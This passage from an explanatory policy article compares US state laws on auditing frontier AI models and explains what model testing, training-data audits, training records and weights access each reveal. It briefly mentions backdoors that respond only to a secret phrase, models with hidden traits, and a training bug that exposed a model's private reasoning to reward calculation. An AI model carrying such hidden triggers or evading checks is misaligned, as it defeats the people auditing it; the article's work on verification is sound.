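Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which requires developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules for accessing, retaining and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and issue a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model. The coalition says that auditors will need access to developers' internal systems, which could in principle include data, training records and weights. But it describes the auditors' task as verifying that a company follows its safety protocols and the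 law. A company could pass such an audit and still release a model that fails on some requests, if its protocols did not test those requests.

The other two states are still doing preparatory work. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study a licensing system and recommend a bill. None of the three measures requires a developer to give anyone access to its data, training process or weights.

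An annual audit is also poorly suited to the pace of change that Brundage and colleagues describe, because a developer could release several models between audits. The required transparency reports provide some information in the meantime, but the company writes them itself.

### What each kind of evidence adds

Testing a model is incomplete too, because a test covers a finite number of prompts. Even a million ordinary prompts would probably miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely shows the exact conditions under which a developer ran its tests, whether the results apply more widely, or whether the developer held back bad results.

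But a test measures the model that people will use, if only on some of the inputs they might give it. If the model helps with a request it should have refused, it has failed, however good its data. Even a complete data audit does not show which model training produced. In aviation research, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) likewise cites a review of certification methods that found none sufficient at every level of criticality, because formal proofs, monitoring during use and limits on a system's design each meet only some of the objectives.

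Auditing the training data can make a test of the model much more informative. Suppose 1% of an assistant's users write in a particular language, and an assessor draws 1,000 harmful prompts in the same proportions. About ten will be in that language. If the model refuses all ten, its failure rate in that language could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Suppose an audit then finds that the safety training contained no examples in that language. The assessor now has a reason to write 300 harmful prompts in it, and if the model refuses them all, the upper limit on its failure rate falls to 1%.

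Records of the training process can also show that the developer trained ten models and reported the best score, in which case the assessor should use the wider margin. They can reveal accidents that don't appear in any dataset or plan, as when Anthropic's training software exposed a model's private reasoning to the reward calculation.

An assessor who has the model's weights can try to prove what the model will do on particular inputs, or look for internal signs of a hidden trait. The assessor can also compare cryptographic hashes to confirm that the company deployed the model that passed the tests. If the hashes differ, the company has changed the weights, and the assessor has to test the new model.
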